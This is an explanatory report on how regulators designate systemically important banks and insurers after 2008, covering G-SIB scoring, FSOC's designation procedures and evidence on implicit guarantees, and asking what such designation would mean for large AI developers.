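# Designating systemically important AI developers and the incentives that designation creates

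## What does it mean to call a company systemically important?

A company is systemically important when its failure would damage a whole system that depends on it, such as a country's banking, as well as its own shareholders, lenders and staff. The term comes from financial regulation. After the 2008 crisis, governments began to designate such banks and insurers, which means naming them and putting them under stricter rules than their competitors. Some officials, scholars and investors now want similar treatment for the largest AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them.

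Supporters expect designation to make a dangerous dependence on the company safer, because the state would watch the company closely and prepare for its failure. Critics expect it to confirm and increase that dependence, because customers and investors would take the label as a sign that the state will never let the company fail.

### How a failure spreads

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm, or in one shared service, spreads and damages a whole system. The standard example is the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, on 15 September 2008. Lehman had borrowed by selling commercial paper, short-term IOUs with no collateral behind them. One holder was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund. Such funds hold pools of short-term loans, and investors treat them almost like bank accounts because each share is supposed to stay worth one dollar. When Lehman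 defaulted, the Reserve Primary Fund wrote its Lehman paper down to zero, its shares fell below a dollar, and it stopped withdrawals.

Investors then ran from other funds too. *Crisis and Panic*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis, describes runs on funds that held no Lehman paper. People left because they feared that others would leave first. The funds cut their purchases of commercial paper, borrowing that way became much more expensive, and industrial companies that used it to pay wages and buy supplies suddenly struggled.

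The loss that starts a financial crisis need not be large. Ben Bernanke (2010), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that world stock markets quite often gained or lost as much in a day as had been lost on risky American mortgages up to that point. The mortgage losses did so much harm because banks and funds relied on short-term borrowing that lenders could cut off overnight.

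*Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which three international financial bodies (the IMF, BIS and FSB) wrote for the G20 governments, sets two conditions for an economic disaster to count as systemic. Damage to the financial system must disrupt services such as lending and payments, and the disruption must be capable of seriously hurting the rest of the economy. A fall in share prices that only makes people poorer does not qualify. The guidance attributes the problem to poor incentives, because each firm weighs its own risks against its own returns and has little reason to consider the harm its failure would do to everyone else.

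### Continental Illinois and "too big to fail"

"Too big to fail" describes a firm whose collapse would be so damaging that people expect the government to rescue it. The phrase entered American politics in 1984 with Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that was the country's seventh largest. Continental had grown fast by lending to oil and gas companies, and had bought $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. State law barred it from opening branches, so it had few ordinary savers and relied on short-term money from other banks and large investors, most of it uninsured. In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy set off a run, and within ten days the bank lost about 30 percent of its funding, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*.

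The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then promised to protect all of the bank's creditors, regardless of the insurance limit. Later that summer it took an 80 percent stake in the parent company. Shareholders lost their investment, top managers lost their jobs, and the FDIC lost about $1.1 billion.

Regulators acted because almost 2,300 other banks had money in Continental Illinois, and 66 of them had placed more than their entire equity capital there (the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses), according to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that this count overstated the danger because it left out both the insured part of each deposit and whatever a liquidator would recover from Continental's loans. William Isaac, the FDIC's chairman, answered that the small banks would probably still have lost more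 than $1 billion, that a number of them would have failed, and that a liquidation would have frozen their money for a long time.

The rescue made the argument impossible to settle. Researchers who later looked for signs of contagion in other banks' share prices found mixed and mostly weak evidence. Any judgement of systemic importance has the same difficulty, because officials have to estimate the effects of a failure before it happens and cannot check their estimate if they prevent it.

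At the congressional hearings, Representative Stewart McKinney said, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." In its history, the FDIC calls the phrase inaccurate and suggests "too big to liquidate". The correction matters because the bank's owners and managers bore the consequences of their mistakes, but its creditors, whose caution normally keeps a bank in check, did not.

A fairly modest bank can also become too big to fail if no acceptable buyer can take it over. The Cleveland Fed's *The 1970s Origins of Too Big to Fail* describes the 1972 rescue of the Bank of the Commonwealth in Detroit, whose assets came to about 0.1 percent of US national income. Regulators would have preferred to sell it to a healthy bank, but Michigan barred buyers from other states, and the three largest banks in Detroit already held 77 percent of deposits. So the FDIC kept Commonwealth open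 under a legal clause for banks "essential" to their community, which Congress seems to have written for small towns with only one bank.

### Implicit guarantees and moral hazard

An implicit guarantee is the belief among lenders and investors that the state would rescue a firm, though no law requires it to. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss.

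Bernanke explained how expecting a government rescue encourages a firm to take more risk and to grow. Lenders normally charge a risky borrower more and monitor it. Once they believe that the state will cover their losses, they do less of both, so risk costs the firm less and it takes more. Cheap funding also gives the firm an advantage over smaller rivals without such backing, and therefore a reason to grow. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies that guaranteed and repackaged American home loans, were among his examples. Investors assumed that the federal government stood behind their debts, so the two companies could borrow cheaply.

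Investors can believe in an implicit guarantee that nobody has promised, and they can be wrong. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent money to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. A portfolio manager at the Reserve Primary Fund told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he then assumed the government would save Lehman too, because Lehman was larger. But Thomas Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's chief lawyer, says in *Too Big to Fail* that the New York Fed never told Lehman to expect taxpayers' money.

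Lenders still expect a rescue when a government says it won't provide one. Bernanke argued that few governments will accept an economic disaster when a rescue costs less, and lenders know this. Even if one administration refused, they would expect the next to agree to a rescue.

### What Lehman and AIG added

On the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy, a group of private banks agreed to finance about $30 billion of its hard-to-sell assets so that Barclays, a British bank, could buy the firm. The plan collapsed because Barclays could not guarantee Lehman's trades before the sale closed without a shareholder vote. Baxter maintained that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to provide an unlimited, unsecured guarantee instead. Economists still dispute whether the law left it no choice.

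A day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), a giant insurer, and took its insurance businesses as collateral. One unit of AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, on securities built from mortgages. It had neither hedged them nor set aside enough capital to cover them. In *American International Group*, Bernanke (2009) told Congress that those who could have lost money if AIG failed included banks with more than $50 billion at stake, state and local governments that had lent over $10 billion, and pension plans that had bought $40 billion of insurance against losses. AIG also had about $20 billion of commercial paper outstanding, much of it held by the kind of funds that investors had just begun to flee after Lehman's default.

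He drew two lessons. First, no agency had the power to take over such a firm, wind it down slowly and make its creditors share the losses, so the government had to choose between a disorderly bankruptcy and a rescue. Second, no supervisor had a proper view of the whole company, so AIG had built up risks that supervisors largely didn't see. Lehman and AIG were not ordinary deposit-taking banks, so rules that applied only to banks did not cover them.

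### Designation

Designation was one response to these lessons. It is an official decision that puts a named firm under extra rules. In finance, such a firm is called a systemically important financial institution, or SIFI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators across countries. Its *Reducing the moral hazard posed by systemically important financial institutions* (2010) defines SIFIs as institutions whose disorderly failure would significantly disrupt the financial system and the economy because of their size, complexity and connections. The FSB wanted SIFIs to hold more funds to absorb losses, face closer supervision, and be prepared to fail in an orderly way without taxpayers losing money.

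An authority that designates companies as systemically important asks what the failure of one particular company would do to everybody else. Two firms may sell the same service with equal care and still receive different treatment, because only one has customers who could quickly switch to another provider. Licensing, by contrast, applies to every firm in a trade, however small, so a village bank needs permission to take deposits just as a global bank does. Product rules also apply regardless of the company, so a car needs working brakes whoever builds it.

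The IMF, BIS and FSB named size, interconnectedness and substitutability as the main criteria for systemic importance. Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply customers could replace a firm's service. The three bodies also thought that importance comes in degrees and changes with conditions, since in a weak economy even a minor failure can start a panic. A list of designated firms still needs a cutoff, and if the authorities publish very exact criteria, firms can arrange their affairs to end up on whichever side of the cutoff they prefer.

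A more basic objection is that the label itself carries information. Jeffrey Dinwoodie (2024), a lawyer for financial companies and a former US Treasury official, told Congress that designation might burden a firm with costs that its rivals escape, or might help it if markets see designation as an implicit guarantee. He would rather have regulators address risky activities across a whole industry and keep designation as a backstop. His testimony doesn't measure either effect, and both could well occur at once.

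### Three meanings for an AI developer

Technology firms were part of this debate before the current AI developers were. *Systemically Important Technology* (Werbach and Zaring, 2023) proposed adapting the post-2008 system to digital platforms, because arguments about monopoly, privacy and online speech had crowded out the question of what happens if a platform fails. For an AI developer, failure could mean financial trouble, badly flawed models or an interruption of service. *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario as AI labs go unchecked* (Frazier, 2024) compared AI companies with Continental Illinois and warned that the public would probably have to save the risk takers in either of the first two cases.

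Insolvency is the meaning closest to the one used in banking. The developer cannot pay its debts, and the harm spreads through other people's finances. Investors write off their shares, lenders write off their loans, and a data-centre owner who borrowed against the developer's future rent may default too. Under the international definition, a crash in AI shares could destroy a great deal of wealth without being systemic. It would become systemic if the losses fell on banks or funds that then stopped lending to everyone else.

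A cyberattack, a technical fault, a court order or a decision to withdraw a model can interrupt a developer's service and harm its customers directly, even if the company has plenty of money. The harm depends more on whether customers can find a substitute than on the developer's debts. Zoom had only about 4,400 employees at the start of 2021, as Werbach and Zaring point out, yet schools and businesses could hardly have functioned without its video calls during the pandemic. Kathleen Day, who has written a book on American financial crises, told Marketplace in *The history of too big to fail* (2023) that the phrase should really be "too essential to fail". She was talking about banks, but her wording fits this kind of harm better than the original does. US financial law already recognises the problem in the systems that settle payments between banks. The legal test that Dinwoodie sets out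 for them covers a "disruption" as well as a failure, so an operator in perfect financial health can meet it.

A company can become insolvent without interrupting its services if someone has prepared for it. When Lehman's parent company went bankrupt, its American brokerage stayed open on overnight credit from the New York Fed, and Barclays took over much of the business within a week. But the British brokerage went straight into administration, a UK insolvency procedure. Baxter describes staff going home without pay and clients whose positions were frozen while prices moved against them.

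Finally, the models themselves could cause widespread harm while the company stays solvent and its service runs normally. Thousands of firms might rely on one model and make the same mistake at the same time, or criminals might use it to break into computer networks. Bank regulation is a poor guide here. Extra capital could help compensate the victims, but it would not make a model safer, and a plan for orderly bankruptcy would never be used.

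The remedies differ accordingly. Frazier wants stricter testing before release, which addresses harm from models but doesn't help a developer that runs out of cash. He also wants public services to keep manual procedures for emergencies, which helps in an interruption whatever its cause. Some remedies conflict. Switching off a harmful model is the quickest way to stop it, but would interrupt the service for every customer who depends on it. A government will find it harder to order a shutdown as the service becomes more indispensable.

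## How were banks and insurers designated after 2008?

Governments created two main procedures. Every year, supervisors score the world's largest banks using reported figures, and a bank that scores above the cut-off joins an international list. In the United States, a council of regulators investigates financial firms other than banks, such as insurers, one company at a time and then votes on whether to designate each one.

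The Financial Stability Board has published a list of global systemically important banks every year since 2011, and the list now has 29 names. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four nonbank financial companies in 2013 and 2014, and all four had lost that designation by the end of 2018.

### How the Basel Committee scores a bank

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes the international list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. It uses a method set out in *Global systemically important banks* by the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres. The method gives each bank a score for how much damage its failure would do to the world economy. The score leaves out how likely the failure is, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same figures get the same score.

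The score has five categories, each worth 20 percent. Size is roughly the total the bank has lent, invested or committed. Cross-border activity covers its claims and debts abroad, because authorities in several countries would have to coordinate if the bank failed. Interconnectedness covers its dealings with other financial firms and the securities it has issued. Substitutability covers services that customers would struggle to find elsewhere, such as processing payments or holding securities for clients. Complexity covers privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) and assets that are hard to value, since both make a failed bank slower and more expensive to wind up.

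The categories contain thirteen indicators between them. For each one, the Committee compares the bank with a sample of large banks:

indicator score = 10,000 × the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample

A bank's share of the sample total is expressed in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. The sample, which represents banks worldwide, includes the 75 largest banks, any others from the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors add. A bank's overall score is the average of its five category scores.

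The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500. It introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that the category was affecting scores more than it intended for banks that dominate payments, safekeeping or underwriting (selling new shares and bonds on behalf of companies). Each category makes up a fifth of the total, so substitutability can now add at most 100 points to a bank's score. The cut-off for the list is 130, so even a bank that handled every payment in the world would need points from other categories to be listed.

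Supervisors can still use their judgement to add such a bank, but the Committee expects them to do so rarely and to document their reasons. It also demands a stronger case from a home supervisor who wants to lower a bank's requirement than from one who wants to raise it.

### From indicators to surcharge

Norwick, an invented bank, reports the amounts below. The sample totals are real figures for the end of 2024, from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

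| Category | Indicator | Norwick (€ billion) | Sample total (€ billion) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2,246 | 112,282 | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad | 796 | 26,525 | 300 |
| | Liabilities abroad | 610 | 21,778 | 280 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms | 226 | 11,305 | 200 |
| | Debts to other financial firms | 245 | 11,117 | 220 |
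| | Securities issued | 364 | 20,204 | 180 |
| Substitutability | Securities held for clients | 2,279 | 227,864 | 100 |
| | Payments | 68,978 | 3,448,906 | 200 |
| | Underwriting | 273 | 9,105 | 300 |
| | Trading in bonds | 2,427 | 242,670 | 100 |
| | Trading in shares and other securities | 2,509 | 250,876 | 100 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, face value | 28,635 | 715,872 | 400 |
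| | Assets without observable market prices | 19 | 756 | 251 |
| | Securities held for trading or sale | 111 | 4,445 | 250 |

Norwick's size score is 200. Its scores for cross-border activity (290), interconnectedness (200) and complexity (300) are simple averages of the indicators in each category. Its substitutability score is 167, a weighted average in which safekeeping and payments count for a third each, and underwriting and trading for a sixth each (the two trading lines form one indicator). The overall score is (200 + 290 + 200 + 167 + 300) ÷ 5 = 231.4, which rounds to 231.

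The Committee then sorts banks into buckets, using thresholds it fixed at the end of 2012. Each bucket has a capital surcharge, which is shareholder funding that a bank must hold above the ordinary minimum. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
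| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, ING and Wells Fargo |

Norwick's score of 231 points puts it at the bottom of bucket 2. If its risk-weighted assets are €800 billion, its surcharge is €12 billion. If it cut its derivatives by a tenth, its complexity score would fall to 287 and its overall score to 229. That would move it into bucket 1 and reduce its surcharge by €4 billion.

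The Basel Committee wants banks to make this calculation, so it publishes the totals and thresholds they need to see how their own decisions would change their surcharge. It also keeps the top bucket, bucket 5, empty as a deterrent. If a bank ever entered it, the Committee would add a sixth bucket with a surcharge of 4.5 percent, according to *Systemically important bank buffers*.

Scores are relative, so a bank's score can fall just because its rivals have grown. If a bank shrinks at the same pace as the others, its score stays the same.

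The list changes little in a typical year. Gandel's *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026) reported two changes on the list of 25 November 2026, with BNP Paribas rising from bucket 2 to bucket 3 and the Japanese bank MUFG falling from bucket 2 to bucket 1. According to Portfolio.hu's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), the FSB attributed the score changes mostly to changes in the banks' business, with complexity having the strongest effect. BNP Paribas has until 1 January 2028 to meet its higher capital requirement.

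The Federal Reserve, which sets the surcharges for American banks, also requires each bank to calculate a second score and apply the higher of the two resulting surcharges. The second score multiplies the bank's own figures by fixed coefficients instead of comparing them with a sample total, so inflation and economic growth can raise it even if the bank's market share stays the same. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed updating these coefficients and then adjusting them every year. It was still preparing the final rule on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

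### What each requirement was for

The surcharge is meant to make failure less likely. A bank can meet it only with common equity, mainly money from shareholders and retained profits, because equity absorbs losses while the bank is still open and does not have to be repaid. A bank that falls short must agree a plan to rebuild its capital and faces limits on dividends until it does. The surcharge's second purpose, which Norwick's case illustrates, is to make it more expensive to be systemically important.

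G-SIBs must issue loss-absorbing debt in case their equity runs out. The authorities can write off these bonds or turn them into shares when the bank is close to failing. Since 2022, most G-SIBs have needed equity and loss-absorbing debt totaling at least 18 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The FDIC protected every creditor of Continental Illinois, but holders of these bonds know in advance that they stand to lose money before taxpayers do. This gives them a reason to watch the bank and charge it more if it takes risks, but only if they believe the authorities will impose the losses.

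A living will is a firm's plan, reviewed by regulators, for winding itself up without public money. It addresses Bernanke's complaint that in 2008 the government had to choose between a disorderly bankruptcy and a rescue. The plan has to show which parts of the firm must keep running, how they would be funded, and who could buy them. American regulators can reject it, and in 2016 they told five of the country's eight G-SIBs, including JPMorgan Chase, that their plans were not credible.

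In a stress test, supervisors estimate a bank's losses in a severe hypothetical recession and check whether it would have enough capital left. They can then demand more capital while investors are still willing to supply it. In the United States, the results directly affect each large bank's capital requirement, which has made the requirement jump from year to year. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes that aim to reduce these swings and make the tests more transparent. Publishing more about a test helps banks plan, but also makes it easier for them to prepare for that test and neglect other dangers.

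Closer supervision is a response to the case of AIG, where no supervisor had a proper view of the whole company. The Federal Reserve supervises a designated firm's entire group, including subsidiaries that no bank or insurance regulator would otherwise examine.

Some of these rules apply to large American banks whether or not they are on the international list, because Congress based them on a bank's size. An insurer had to be individually designated before such rules applied to it.

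### FSOC's three stages and six factors

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010. FSOC has ten voting members, most of them heads of financial regulators, and the Treasury Secretary chairs it. The council can put a financial company other than a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The company must do mainly financial business, so this power does not cover a software company, no matter how many banks depend on it.

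Congress directed FSOC to promote market discipline by ending the expectation that the government will shield shareholders and creditors from losses, an expectation that creates moral hazard (FSOC, Federal Register, 2026). Lawmakers evidently believed that designation could weaken this implicit guarantee, while critics expect designation to strengthen it.

The law lets FSOC designate a company if serious financial distress at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, or if the nature, size or mix of its activities could do so even without distress. FSOC used the first ground for all four of its designations.

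FSOC's guidance of 2012 laid down three stages:

1. Staff picked out companies with at least $50 billion of assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds: $30 billion of credit default swaps on the company's own debt, $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities, $20 billion of debt, assets of 15 times equity, or short-term debt above 10 percent of assets.
2. They studied those companies more closely, using public information and regulators' records.
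3. FSOC notified the companies that still worried it and asked them for confidential data.

FSOC then voted on a proposed designation. The company could ask for a hearing, after which FSOC voted again. A designation needed the support of two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary.

FSOC's analysis used six factors. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability concerned the damage a company's failure would do. The other three concerned how vulnerable the company was. They were leverage (how much of its business ran on borrowed money), liquidity risk together with maturity mismatch (whether it owed money at short notice but owned things it could not sell quickly), and how closely regulators already watched it. FSOC did not weight the factors or combine them in a formula. It could therefore consider each company's particular circumstances, but a company could not calculate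 in advance whether it would qualify or what it would have to change.

AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial group General Electric, were designated in July 2013. Prudential Financial, a large life insurer, followed in September.

### MetLife goes to court

MetLife, then the largest life insurer in the United States, entered the third stage in July 2013, and FSOC designated it in December 2014 by nine votes to one. FSOC reasoned that if MetLife got into serious trouble, the firms that had lent to it or traded with it would lose money. Customers might also cash in their policies, which would force MetLife to sell bonds quickly and push down prices for other bondholders. Roy Woodall, the council's independent insurance expert, dissented because he considered these scenarios implausible.

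MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer, of the federal district court in Washington, cancelled the designation. She found that FSOC had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. FSOC had said in the guidance that it would examine a company's vulnerability, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It also had not estimated how large other firms' losses would be, and it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She held that a regulator could not call its decision reasonable while ignoring the costs, which might themselves weaken the company.

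The first of these findings concerns a disagreement about what designation is for. The Basel Committee deliberately ignores the likelihood of failure. That choice is defensible because regulators in 2007 were poor judges of which firms would fail, and a firm may look so safe that its lenders have stopped checking it. But if a firm is very unlikely to get into trouble, extra rules bring little benefit and still cost money. Collyer did not have to decide which view is right, because she held FSOC to its published guidance, which FSOC could have openly rewritten.

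FSOC appealed the MetLife judgment but dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration, so no higher court ruled on the judge's reasoning. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, links the judgment to FSOC's current plan to weigh costs and benefits.

FSOC itself voted to remove the designations of the other three companies. It released GE Capital in June 2016, after General Electric had sold most of the business. It released AIG in September 2017, by six votes to three, after AIG had become much smaller. Prudential was the last, in October 2018. It had not shrunk in the same way, and FSOC mainly revised its estimate of the harm that the company's failure would do.

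In 2016, the Federal Reserve proposed capital and risk-management standards for the three designated insurers, but it never made them final, so none of the insurers had to hold a capital surcharge like a G-SIB's. Their experience can show how companies respond to the label and to the prospect of stricter rules, but not how well a full set of rules would have worked.

### Clearing and payment utilities

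FSOC has a separate power to designate organisations that settle payments and trades, called "financial market utilities". It designated eight in 2012. They include the operator of CHIPS, a network for large dollar payments between banks, and several clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee that each side gets what it is owed.

Those designations have caused far less conflict, partly because each company runs a shared service with few or no substitutes and already had a federal regulator. The companies also benefit from designation, which may give them an account at the Federal Reserve and, in an emergency, the ability to borrow from it. MetLife, at least officially, could expect only costs from designation.

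### Regulating firms or regulating activities

Designation is a form of entity-based regulation, which applies rules to named firms or kinds of firm, while activities-based regulation applies rules to anyone who engages in a practice. For example, if regulators worry that insurers lend out their bonds and invest the cash collateral in risky assets, they can designate the largest insurer that does so, or they can limit the practice for everyone.

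The two main arguments for starting with activities are that an activity rule covers every firm doing the same risky thing, and that it avoids the unequal costs Dinwoodie warned about. The wider coverage matters because several mid-sized firms can together cause as much trouble as one very large firm. *Back to the Future* (2026), an analysis of FSOC's latest plans by the law firm Debevoise, notes that FSOC itself acknowledges the approach may be less precise, especially where several regulators have to act together.

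The American law professors Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz took that objection much further in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019). They argued that the two approaches complement each other and that policymakers had wrongly come to treat them as substitutes. They thought activity rules were particularly hard to make work in the United States because authority is split among many agencies, each responsible for its own kind of firm or product. They warned that giving up designation, or adding so much procedure that it became very hard to use, would leave the country exposed to another AIG or Lehman.

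AIG provides some support for both sides. Selling swaps was an activity, and a rule requiring every seller to hold capital against them might have prevented the disaster without anyone designating AIG. But the danger also came from how the group was structured. One small unit sold swaps backed by the whole company's credit, and an authority that looked only at swaps, or only at insurance policies, could have missed that danger.

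FSOC's limited powers strengthen the professors' objection. Apart from designation, it can do little more than urge other agencies to act. It may recommend tougher standards for an activity, but the agency that receives the recommendation can decline. If it does, or if no agency has authority over the activity, designation is one of the few tools left.

International supervisors also moved away from designating individual insurers. The FSB named nine global insurers as systemically important in 2013, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial. It replaced the list in 2022 with a framework that monitors activities across the whole industry as well as individual insurers.

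### FSOC changes its guidance again and again

Congress left much of the procedure to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), whose majority and chair usually change with the presidency. FSOC replaced its 2012 guidance in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, and replaced the 2019 version in 2023, under Joe Biden. The 2023 version, *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations*, took effect on 16 January 2024. On 25 March 2026, in Trump's second term, FSOC voted unanimously to propose returning to most of the 2019 approach.

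| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where FSOC starts | With activities | Wherever the risk seems to call for | With activities |
| Cost-benefit analysis before designation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Estimate of how likely distress is | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meaning of a "threat" to financial stability | Severe damage to the wider economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the wider economy |

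In 2023, the Financial Stability Oversight Council thought the order of steps set in 2019 would stop it from acting in time. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said the process could take six years. Her successor, Scott Bessent, prefers to look at practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms", as he put it in the US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*.

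Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would first monitor markets for products or practices that could cause a crisis, asking what might set it off, how it would spread, and how badly it would hurt the financial system and then the economy. It would next turn to existing regulators, and could ask them to reply in writing with what they intend to do. It would consider a particular company only if that failed. Before designating the company, it would explain how to reduce the danger and, as Debevoise reports, would generally expect a remedy within 180 days. A company that complied could avoid designation.

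Under the proposal, FSOC would estimate a company's likelihood of distress as part of judging what designation would achieve, and would designate the company only if the expected benefits justified the costs. It would not have to show that distress is reasonably likely, because failures are hard to predict. This approach meets the main points of Collyer's ruling, but it gives a company many more estimates to dispute in court. The benefit of preventing a rare crisis is very hard to quantify, whereas the company can document its compliance costs in detail.

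FSOC would also start to treat rules that hold back economic growth as a possible risk to financial stability in their own right. Debevoise thinks this may help companies argue against new burdens, and expects the proposal as a whole to make designation less likely and draw more attention to market-wide practices. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). It also called on the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would make FSOC consider alternatives before it designates a company. A statute would be harder than guidance for the next administration to undo.

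FSOC does not appear to have finalised its proposed guidance by early December 2026. The public comment period closed on 14 May. Staff presented the comments at FSOC's July meeting, and members agreed to keep working towards a final text, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's account of the next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on a budget and on earlier minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 version remains in force until FSOC adopts a replacement.

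None of these reversals has led to a designation. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies*, published in July 2026, covers December 2019 to July 2024. The inspectors general set out to judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate for dealing with threats to stability, but declined to reach a conclusion because FSOC was about to change the guidance. They found that FSOC's committee on designations had not met during the period, although its charter requires quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation and that other committees were watching for risks. The inspectors general accepted this and suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

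## What did designation do to the firms that received it?

Before 2008, American banks that lenders thought too big to fail could borrow more cheaply, and other banks paid billions of dollars extra for mergers that would put them in that group. The post-crisis reforms seem to have weakened that advantage. Lenders to the largest American banks now charge more for the risk of loss, though they still think a rescue is much more likely than not. Official designation left the named banks worse off overall, because it raised their value to investors by less than the rules cost them.

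These effects are hard to separate because a designated bank usually got the label and the rules at the same time, and many investors had expected a rescue long before either. The most useful studies look at cases where only one thing changed, such as when a state guarantee ended or a merger took a bank past a certain size.

### Paying to become too big to fail

The closest thing to a test of the label alone came in 1984, after the rescue of Continental Illinois. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, implied to Congress that regulators could not let any of the 11 largest banks close, but he attached no new rules. *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail* (Brewer and Jagtiani, 2011) summarizes Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw's study of share prices on that day. Banks that investors believed were covered gained 1.3 percent on average, after adjusting for the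 wider market, and the biggest and riskiest gained most. The typical bank that was not covered lost about 0.2 percent, and those just below the cut-off lost most.

O'Hara and Shaw used the list of banks printed in the *Wall Street Journal*, which differed from the Comptroller's list. Prices therefore followed what investors believed, whether or not officials had meant it. Donald Morgan and Kevin Stiroh later found that the named banks' bonds had credit ratings about one notch higher than other banks' bonds, and that this advantage lasted into the 1990s.

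Brewer and Jagtiani studied how much banks would pay for this status. For each of 406 mergers between listed American banks from 1991 to 2004, they calculated the premium, which is the price offered for the target minus its market value five trading days before the announcement. They then compared premiums in mergers that lifted the combined bank above $100 billion in assets with premiums in all the others, allowing for differences in the two banks' growth, capital, relative size, riskiness and location.

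Eight mergers took the buyer across the $100 billion line, and those buyers paid at least $15.3 billion extra, at least half of the total premium. The merging banks' combined share value also rose more around the announcement than in other deals. Afterwards the enlarged banks could issue bonds at lower interest rates. Buyers already above $100 billion got no such saving when they took over a smaller bank, which suggests that the saving came from crossing the line.

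The $15.3 billion estimate rests on only eight deals. No regulator had named $100 billion as a threshold; Brewer and Jagtiani tried several and chose the one that investors seemed to care about. They acknowledge that it also roughly divided national banks from regional ones, so buyers may have paid part of the premium for national reach or market power. The result was also weaker when they measured the premium as a percentage of the target's price. But the estimate counts only what the targets' shareholders received, so the full advantage was larger if the buyers' shareholders and lenders also gained.

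### What German banks did without a guarantee

A guarantee creates moral hazard, but it also lowers a bank's funding costs and so raises its franchise value, the value of its expected future profits. The owners then have more to lose if the bank fails. Taking the guarantee away could therefore make the bank either more careful or less.

Germany's savings banks, which belong to local governments, had explicit state guarantees. Private banks complained to the European Commission that these were an unfair subsidy, and in July 2001 the German government agreed to end them. New debt did not lose the guarantee completely until July 2005. No banking crisis had forced the change, so researchers had a rare chance to study it without also measuring the effects of a crisis.

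*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) followed 452 savings banks and about 88,000 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. It measured each customer's riskiness with a Z-score, which combines profits, sales, debts and other items from a company's accounts and is higher for safer companies. After 2001, the average borrower's Z-score was 7.5 percent higher and the average loan was 17.2 percent smaller. Customers also paid interest rates 0.46 percentage points higher, even though they had become safer.

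The savings banks dropped their riskiest customers and became choosier about new ones. Those that had been riskier beforehand, and so had benefited more from the guarantee, changed the most. German banks that had never had the guarantee (877 in the version published in 2014) showed no such shift. The savings banks' bonds also became more expensive to issue right after the announcement, while other banks' bonds did not. These results fit the moral hazard account well.

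The same decision had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, the large regional banks that the German states own together with the savings banks. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) compared their lending to companies with that of other banks and found no significant difference in the period before July 2001. Afterwards the Landesbanken lent to riskier companies and charged them less, and the Landesbanken that expected the largest cuts to their credit ratings changed their lending the most.

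Fischer and colleagues blame the four-year transition. The Landesbanken knew that their future profits would fall, so they had less to lose. But they could keep selling guaranteed bonds until 2005, so their lenders still had no reason to watch them. They sold as many as they could and looked for ways to invest the money. Among other things, they backed investment vehicles that bought mortgage securities with short-term borrowing, and came to sponsor about 7 percent of the world market for that kind of debt before the market froze in 2007.

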